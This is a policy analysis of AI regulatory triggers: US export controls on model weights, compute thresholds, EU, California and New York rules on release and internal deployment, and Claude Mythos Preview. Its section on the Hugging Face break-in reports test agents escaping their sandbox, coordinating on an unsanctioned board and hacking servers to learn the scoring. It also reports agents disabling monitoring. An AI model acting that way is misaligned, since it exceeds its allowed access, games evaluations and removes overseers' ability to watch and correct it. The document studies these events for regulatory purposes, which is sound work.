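The control exempted open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download. It also exempted closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if the models were weaker than the best open model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free.

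The binding text compared amounts of compute instead of capabilities. It exempted a closed model if its training took fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open model with the best published methods. If that number were 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been exempt, even if secret training methods had made it better than every open model. This could easily have happened, because the bureau believed that closed developers had such methods. The text added that the number should not fall as methods improved. This gave exporters certainty, but it meant that the exemption could only grow.

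### Why the moment of transfer?

The rule used training compute to determine which models it covered, and it required a licence when their weights were transferred. A company could have trained a model with 10^27 operations and used it in its US offices for years without applying for a licence. It would have needed one to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, even though the model's capabilities had not changed.

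There is good reason to require permission before the weights are transferred, because requiring it afterwards would be nearly useless. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can make it refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards much more easily. The holder can also copy the file, and nobody can recall the copies. The bureau warned that a terrorist group with the weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. A similar argument supports treating live face searches differently, since an officer may have only a minute to correct a mistake, but the argument is stronger for weights because a leak can never be corrected.

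The trouble is that a private transfer is only one of the ways in which people gain a model's capabilities.

| Event | Who gains the capability | Licence under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A US company sends the weights to a Brazilian firm | The firm, permanently | Required, and probably refused |
| The firm sends questions to the model on a US server | The firm, while its account lasts | Not required |
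| The US company uses the model in its own US offices | The company | Not required |
| A foreign spy copies the weights | A foreign government, permanently | Required, but spies don't apply |
| The US company publishes the weights | Everyone, permanently | Not required |

In keeping with long-standing practice, the 2025 rule added no restrictions on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which customers' software sends requests to a hosted model. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau had historically not treated foreigners' use of software on a US server as an export, as long as they could not download the software.

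A company that hosts its model can refuse a foreign user's request for help breaking into a network, notice a suspicious pattern or close the account. It can't do this when the user runs a private copy, though the hosted model may still give the same answer. A rule that leads companies to host models instead of sending them abroad therefore does some good, but how much depends on the companies' safeguards, which this rule didn't regulate.

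The rule addressed theft only indirectly, through conditions on storage. Companies that relied on the exception for friendly countries had to keep the weights on dedicated devices, vet the staff who could reach them, and limit how fast data could leave. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the rule, any connection that could leak the weights within six months had to be a narrow, well-defined API. This standard is demanding because a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a leak of one megabit per second, slower than most video streams, would copy the whole model in six months. A company that kept its weights in the United States and sought no authorisation under the rule had none of these duties, although its servers would have been just as attractive to a spy.

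### Why publishing was legally safer than sending

US export law does not apply to published technology or software. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that 4E091 therefore did not control open weights. The rule's security guidelines also said that nothing in them should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

Suppose a US company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a hospital group in India wants its own copy so that patient records never leave its computers. The company would have needed a licence to send the weights, and the bureau would normally have refused it. Sending them without one would have breached export law, which can carry a prison sentence. But the company could have put the weights on a public website without a licence, and both the hospital group and a weapons laboratory in North Korea could then have downloaded them.

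In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Open weights help small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation tools. The bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep watching.

These are good reasons for exempting the open models of early 2025, but they don't justify an exemption with no upper limit, which would have applied equally to an open model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Few companies would probably give away a very expensive model just to avoid a licence, but the rule would not have stopped a company that wanted to publish anyway. Publication would also have weakened the control on other models, because every closed model trained with less compute than the new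 open one would have become exempt too.

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, since someone who has downloaded a very large model still needs powerful hardware to run it.

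### From non-enforcement to repeal

Two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, gave the instruction. The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to replace it, but left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations.

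The replacement took a long time. The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. US agencies must submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can reject them. The department argued that it had only started a longer process and described how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued a year after the announcement, rejected that argument. The policy applied to every company, involved no draft or consultation, and in effect suspended the duty to get a licence.

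GAO contrasted this with a 12-month relief period for student borrowers, during which they still owed payments and interest kept accruing. It also noted the department's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", an effect that a purely internal instruction would be unlikely to have. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that the department had to submit it to Congress. The department did not have to submit the planned repeal because it was not yet final. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the 2025 rule remained legally in effect, which left companies to decide how much risk to take.

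This uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091. As of December 2026, the United States therefore has no export control with a training-compute threshold for model weights. Older rules that cover almost any unpublished technology, such as the embargoes on Iran and North Korea, still apply.

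The November rule moves the control from weights to chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries.

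This partly departs from the idea that only a physical transfer matters. As Morrison Foerster explains, the control also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. But the rule targets companies that use chips to train their own models, so it does not replace the control on weights.

The government has also restricted particular models by name. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July 2026 that the government would lift export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that users would probably regain access. If those users had been using hosted models, the controls went further than the 2025 rule, which did not restrict hosted access. Restricting models by name avoids having to choose a threshold, but officials have to notice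 each dangerous model and act in time.

### How to count training compute

The 2025 rule explained how to count operations. During training, a model makes a prediction about each piece of data and then adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the adjustment takes about four. For a model trained on text, this gives:

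training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

A model with one trillion weights trained on 20 trillion fragments would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceed the US threshold. With 15 trillion fragments, it would need 9 × 10^25 and fall just below. Many models use only some of their weights for each fragment, and only those weights count in the calculation. If the same model used 100 billion weights for each fragment, training on 20 trillion fragments would take only 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

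Exporters had to count the operations used in later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and select data. The hardest case was a model trained on another model's output. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it private, and uses its answers to train a small model with another 10^25. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, although its own training took only a tenth of the threshold.

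To address this, the bureau required exporters to add the operations that produced the training data if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter also had to add the operations used to train that model. In this example, the small model would count as having used more than 2.1 × 10^26 operations and need a licence. This was a sensible way to close the gap, though a company could have avoided the rule by keeping the share at 10% or less. The rule also made compute harder to count, which weakens one of the main arguments for using compute as the threshold.

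### Why regulators chose compute

The argument for a compute threshold is that developers can work out training compute easily and early. The Bureau of Industry and Security also called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, but said it would consider better measures if they became available. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold, and California and New York use the same number in their laws on frontier models.

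The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, and its developer has extra duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. Publishing the weights does not remove the extra duties, so the Act avoids the odd US exemption for published weights.

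Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger a notification and further scrutiny, including tests of its capabilities. Regulators would then use the test results, rather than the compute figure, to help decide which safeguards the developer needs. It is acceptable for such a filter to catch harmless models, because they leave the process after the tests.

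The EU partly follows this advice. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, but the developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other facts, such as its benchmark results and number of users.

The US rule made much more depend on compute. It nearly banned sending a model's weights to most of the world if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. A closed model was exempt if it needed less compute than the best open one, but a test result showing that it was harmless could not exempt it. The bureau could still approve individual applications, but its default would have been to refuse. Heim and Koessler's advice counts against that design, even if the bureau was right about the danger.

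### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability halves roughly every four and a half months. For a model that would have taken 10^26 operations in January 2025:

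operations needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

| Date | Operations needed for the same capability | Reaches the US threshold of 10^26? | Exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| July 2025 | 4.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| January 2026 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| July 2026 | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| January 2027 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

On these figures, a developer could have matched the weakest model covered by the US rule using less compute than the EU's threshold by about the end of April 2026. In January 2027, 10^26 operations should achieve what would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 two years earlier, so a fixed threshold permits much more capability each year.

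The sixfold figure is an estimate, and progress may be faster for some skills than for others, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same capability would need one-ninth of the compute after two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

A threshold of 10^26 operations can miss new advances as well as older capabilities that have come to need less compute. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. The 2025 rule would not have required a licence to send those models' weights to anyone. If Mythos 5 or Fable 5 was among them, the threshold would have missed a model that the government considered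 dangerous enough to restrict by name.

The same evidence does not show that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has failed, because a model that uses fewer than 10^26 can still be several times above that threshold. But it is only ten times lower than the US threshold, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate.

Regulators could lower the threshold regularly. The AI Act allows the Commission to do this and lists better algorithms as a reason. How far to lower it depends on what regulators fear. If they fear a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. It would then cover more and more developers, including universities and small companies, until the rule became very hard to enforce. If they fear whatever the newest models can do, the threshold should follow the compute that frontier developers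 use, which could mean raising it. A single number cannot do both, but the bureau tried to make it do so in the 2025 rule. It justified the threshold by the dangerous things the next generation of models could do, but it also exempted closed models as open ones caught up.

Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the evidence on training runs, because developers also use compute for experiments that lead to better methods. A company's total computing capacity may therefore be a better sign that it can build a frontier model than the compute it uses for any one training run. A threshold based on total capacity would probably take longer to become outdated, though it would also cover large firms that use their computers for other purposes.

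### The five tests

If the harm is a hostile government or terrorist group obtaining a dangerous capability, a transfer trigger has low coverage. It applies to private transfers, but the bureau observed that developers already kept their most advanced weights closely held. It doesn't cover hosted use or publication, and a licence requirement doesn't prevent theft. Excess would probably have been high, since most foreign companies that want a copy of a model have ordinary commercial reasons. The exception for companies from friendly countries would have exempted many of them from needing a licence, but not the Indian hospital.

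A company that publishes its model's weights avoids the trigger, in the sense used here, and increases the danger. Hosting the model instead of sending the weights abroad does not count as avoidance, because it reduces the danger.

Outsiders cannot easily observe the export of a model's weights or the compute used to train it. A two-terabyte file can cross a border in under half an hour on a fast connection, without going through customs. Kaplan writes that public estimates of training compute for Claude models have typically been too high. The 2025 rule also let exporters use official guidance to decide for themselves whether a model was exempt because it was weaker than the best open model, so a mistaken or dishonest decision could have gone unnoticed.

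The rule's best feature is its lead time. A developer can often tell that it will need a licence months before the weights exist, and it must get the licence before transferring them. Theft comes without such warning, and a company may discover it only after the copy has left the country.

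## Laws that begin at release, and models used inside companies first

The US export rule applied when a company sent a model's weights abroad. The main laws on frontier models in the European Union, California and New York tie many of their duties to release instead. By then the developer has often used the model for some time. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff could use for six months before the public could.

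All three laws also contain duties for internal deployment, but these are vaguer and mostly confidential. The difference became important in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had never meant to release the most capable model involved.

### Markets, services and research in the EU

The AI Act mainly begins to apply when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it in the EU as part of a business, even for free. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, including the company's own use. A bank in Madrid that builds a system to screen job applicants and uses it only in its own offices has therefore put it into service.

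The Act's starting point is less clear for general-purpose models, because the Act treats them separately from the systems that companies build on them. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, covers systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but mentions only placing on the market for models. Read alone, it would let a developer use a model internally for years without any duties. However, Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal deployment, because a model usually needs tools and connections to the company's computers to do useful work, and these make it part of a system.

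The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk are an exception and should always be subject to the relevant duties. The drafters apparently wanted the Act to cover the strongest models even when a company uses them only internally. But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and "own use" in the Act means use in the EU. A company that runs its newest model only in San Francisco could argue that it has not yet done anything in Europe. Pistillo examines the possible reply that the Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output, but still considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment.

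Article 2 also contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research. This would cover a model trained to deceive so that safety researchers can study deception. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

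Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should cover a model that helps engineers build the company's next commercial product. Such work is product development rather than science, and Article 2(8) stops applying once the company starts using the system. Both readings are sensible, but a developer can reply that it is still testing the model while using it, and this will often be true.

Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. If a model has systemic risk, signatories must assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, including before release. Pistillo notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But the most informative document, a Model Report with detailed test results, is due only when the company places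 the model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mainly see the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

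A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

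Large developers have other duties that apply before release. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including a model evading oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot see these summaries. The law also protects employees who work on serious incidents from retaliation if they report grave dangers to the authorities, whether or not the company has released the model.

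New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies most of California's wording, including the definition of "deploy". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that it also added the quarterly summaries.

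New York went further than California in one respect, by making development itself a trigger. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and each day without one can cost it $1,000. But the items the statute lists for the statement are the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials could learn that a company exists without learning anything about its models.

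| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due at release | Model Report with test results, for regulators | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Due for internal deployment | Risk assessment throughout the model's life, if the Act applies | Published framework and confidential summaries | As in California, plus a disclosure statement before development |
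| Deadline for reporting an incident | Depends on the kind of incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Research exemption | Purely scientific research, and testing before release or service | None | Academic research at New York universities |
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### What the laws leave open

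Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, assessment at fixed moments, and information that only the company holds.

In the two states, the scope problem comes largely from the word "extensively", which neither statute defines. It could refer to how many employees use a model, how many hours they use it, or how much the company relies on the results. Often there is also no obvious day when extensive use begins. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of using several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on".

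Fixed assessments suit a finished product, but companies keep changing the models they use themselves. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January. In February, engineers train it further every day, give it new tools and build it into more of their work. By March it may be able to do far more than it could in January. The company owes no new disclosure until its next quarterly summary if its own criteria treat each change as minor. The EU Code is better designed here because it ties reassessment to changes such as new tools or more computing power at the time of use. But the company still decides whether those changes undermine its earlier case that the model is safe.

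Regulators have few ways to check such decisions. In California and New York they receive summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither state's law gives them a way to verify the summaries. They may not know which companies to question, because a company's duties depend on facts such as training compute, which outsiders usually cannot see. A federal bill from September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know there was something to ask for. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would also not affect a model that never left the company.

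### Harms that need no release

An unreleased model can be more valuable to a thief than any model on sale. Protecting it takes isolated computers, strict access controls and staff monitoring, which all slow development. Kwon and Casper argue that competition pushes companies to accept weaker security. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. But under both state laws, theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a model and used it quietly, the developer would probably not have to report the theft. This is a serious flaw because a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt.

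Employees can also misuse a model. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because these are more useful for research. Someone with access could get help that the public version would refuse to give. An employee who can change an internal agent's instructions could make it cause harm, either deliberately or by writing the instructions badly.

The effects of using AI to do AI research are more disputed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals ("scheming") might help build its successors and gain access to more and more of the company's resources before anyone noticed. The research might also speed up so much that one company gained enormous power without the public or the government knowing.

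METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is evidence of faster progress, not of scheming or a seizure of power, but either danger, if real, could arise well before release.

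Finally, a model can do damage by its own actions, without a thief or a malicious employee.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) called this an unprecedented cyber incident and said the models had been looking for the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

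Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first related activity to May, the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The public learned of the break-in from Hugging Face in mid-July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

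The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI first called "an even more capable pre-release model". This wording implies that Sol was already public. A week later, OpenAI said the stronger model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a demand by 15 states, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The model did get out in the ordinary sense, but under California's definition a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. OpenAI did not offer the model to Hugging Face or anyone else.

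Sol had already been released, but for the test OpenAI had made it less likely to refuse hacking requests and had switched off the filters that protect the public version. A transparency report on the public version would therefore have described a safer product than the one that took part in the attack.

### Which duties would have applied?

In the EU, OpenAI did not have to produce a Model Report for the prototype because it never placed the model on the market. Article 2(8) also appears to exempt this kind of test. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and this one was unplanned.

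OpenAI more plausibly had a duty to report a serious incident. The Code counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and Kwon and Casper read it as applying throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases the model. The case for this duty is clearer for Sol than for the prototype, assuming that OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market. Under the Act as adopted, however, the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the attack was over.

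SB 53 was already in force, but it required no transparency report for the prototype because OpenAI never deployed it. The law's duty to manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, fits these events well. If OpenAI violated its own framework, the state could seek up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 covers the prototype only if training it took more than 10^26 operations. Even a frontier model may take fewer, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reported of some Claude models. A court might also have to decide whether testing a model counts as using it.

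OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in as a critical safety incident either. The statute lists four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute exempts evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, not an escape from its own controls, so the exemption may not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

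A later discovery may fit the fourth kind better. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, but its 72-hour deadline would have been much more useful than California's 15-day one. If the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery of an incident, New York's deadline would have fallen on 30 June, eight days before the main attack began, and California's on 12 July, at the height of the attack. But either deadline would have depended on OpenAI's staff recognising a critical incident, and they had just decided to let the test continue.

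California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Boone, Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

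A public-nuisance claim does not require a released model or a minimum amount of training compute, so it may suit the break-in better than a statute written for frontier models. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, in this case four months after, and the court may not accept the theory.

### The case for waiting until release

Release is still a good trigger for some duties. It is public, so a company cannot easily deny it. It also multiplies the number of people who might misuse the model. Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to attempt a serious crime (an invented figure). The expected number of such people is 0.005 among 5,000 employees and 500 among 500 million users. The company can also vet its employees, which it cannot do with the public.

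A release trigger also avoids burdening research. Developers train many experimental models and soon discard most of them, and a detailed report on each would take time and give regulators little useful information. Kwon and Casper accept that rules which start too early could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments, and that companies have real trade secrets to protect. OpenAI ran its July evaluation to find out what its models could do. If a law made such tests very difficult, companies might discover dangerous skills only after release.

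These are good reasons to make the heaviest duties on public misuse begin at release, but they don't justify leaving everything before release to the company. The number of human users is also a poor measure of the danger from agents, since hundreds of agents joined the July attack without any employee telling them to.

### Earlier triggers

Stix and colleagues first reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both signed later that year, largely ruled out this reading in their own states by defining deployment as giving third parties access. They deal with internal use in separate provisions. This makes the law clearer, but a duty applies to internal use only if lawmakers expressly extended it.

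Other industries show that regulation before release is practical. US drug companies must submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a medicine on people, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Stix and colleagues found rules on internal access and use in fields such as dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. They recommend that AI companies test models for scheming before using them internally, limit access to staff who need it, and set up a board and a team to supervise internal deployment. Companies would also share information about internal systems with selected government agencies and agree emergency plans with them.

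A proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would fit more easily into current laws. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes a single kind of risk report that would suit the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. The report could usually focus on the most capable or riskiest model, so minor experiments would need little paperwork. Details about insider threats would mainly go to regulators in confidence.

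This would close much of the gap between quarterly summaries, because the developer would have to report when the danger changed. It would do less to limit the developer's control of information, since the developer would still decide which models were "substantially" more capable and would write the report itself.

Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on what a system does inside the company. Duties could begin when the company relies on the system's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. The safeguards condition would have covered the July test, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals. But regulators would find it hard to check these facts from outside the company. A limit on the total compute a company may use to run a model before it has to comply would be easier to verify but would track the risk less closely. Lawmakers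 could combine the two, so that the limit would still cover companies that describe every use as research.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies might cut back on releases to gain an advantage over competitors. Some employees later saw safety as another reason to do so. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

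OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic is right about internal use. If a company does not release a model, strangers cannot ask it for help with a weapon. But the company may then use the model more heavily for its own research, with fewer safeguards and wider access to its systems. Thieves would still want the weights, and the model could still act on its own. Stopping training, or locking the model away as OpenAI did with its prototype, would reduce these dangers much more than withholding release would.

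A law that begins at release makes it slightly more attractive for a company to keep a model for internal use, because the company then avoids the law's duties. Today's duties are mostly reports, which cost very little compared with the income from a successful product, so they probably have little effect on the decision. A licence requirement or a strict test at release would affect it much more. Such a rule could keep a dangerous model from the public, which might be the right result, but it could also lead the company to use the same model internally without any comparable check.

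The public would also know least about the models that companies considered most dangerous. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a transparency report on a model it never deploys. The state would receive confidential summaries but would have no way to verify them. One possible penalty Kwon and Casper mention is blocking a model's release until the company meets its internal duties, but this wouldn't deter a company that had decided not to release the model. Fines scaled to revenue, another of their options, would work whether or not the company planned a release.

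### The five tests

A law that takes effect at release covers nearly all misuse by the public. It misses theft before release, misuse by employees, dangers from automated research and damage a model does by itself inside the company. The internal duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover some of these cases, but only for models above the compute threshold and, for the most part, only for large developers.

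Excess is probably high, because most new models cause no catastrophe. This matters little while the main duty is to publish a report that developers often write anyway, but it would matter more if that duty applied to every experimental model.

A company can avoid triggering a law that begins at release by keeping its model internal. This removes the danger from outside users, but the dangers from the model's use inside the company remain. In California and New York, a company can also give outsiders access without it counting as deployment, as long as the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This helps independent testers such as METR, but a company could stretch the exception to cover a long trial with a business partner.

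Release is the easiest of these triggers to observe, while extensive internal use is among the hardest because an outsider may learn of it only from an employee or an accident. Hugging Face, not a regulator, first told the public about the break-in.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide little lead time even for public misuse, because they let a developer publish its report at the moment of release. For internal harms, a duty that begins at release comes too late, or never takes effect if the model isn't released. The quarterly summaries can also miss a short crisis. For example, less than three weeks passed between the first known alert at OpenAI and the peak of the attack.

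## Claude Mythos Preview and government checks before release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at breaking into software, so the company offered it only to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws. The model's capabilities determined how many people got it and when, although California's law counts giving a model to 50 customers as deployment, just as it does giving it to 50 million.

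### Six weeks inside the company

Early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, dates the start of internal use to 24 February, exactly six weeks before the announcement.

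In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These are flaws that the software maker doesn't yet know about. After finding a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into something useful, such as a way to read protected memory, and usually has to combine several such steps to take over a machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to do all of this.

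In April, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. A month later, a newer version with the same name completed both of the institute's simulated networks, including one that no model had completed before. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other.

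Anthropic's written safety policy did not require the limited release, according to a footnote in the system card. The company relied on its own judgement of the test results, and a less cautious company could have sold the model to everyone despite the same results. The restriction also applied only to outsiders, while Anthropic's staff went on using the model heavily for programming and other work.

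### Who got access

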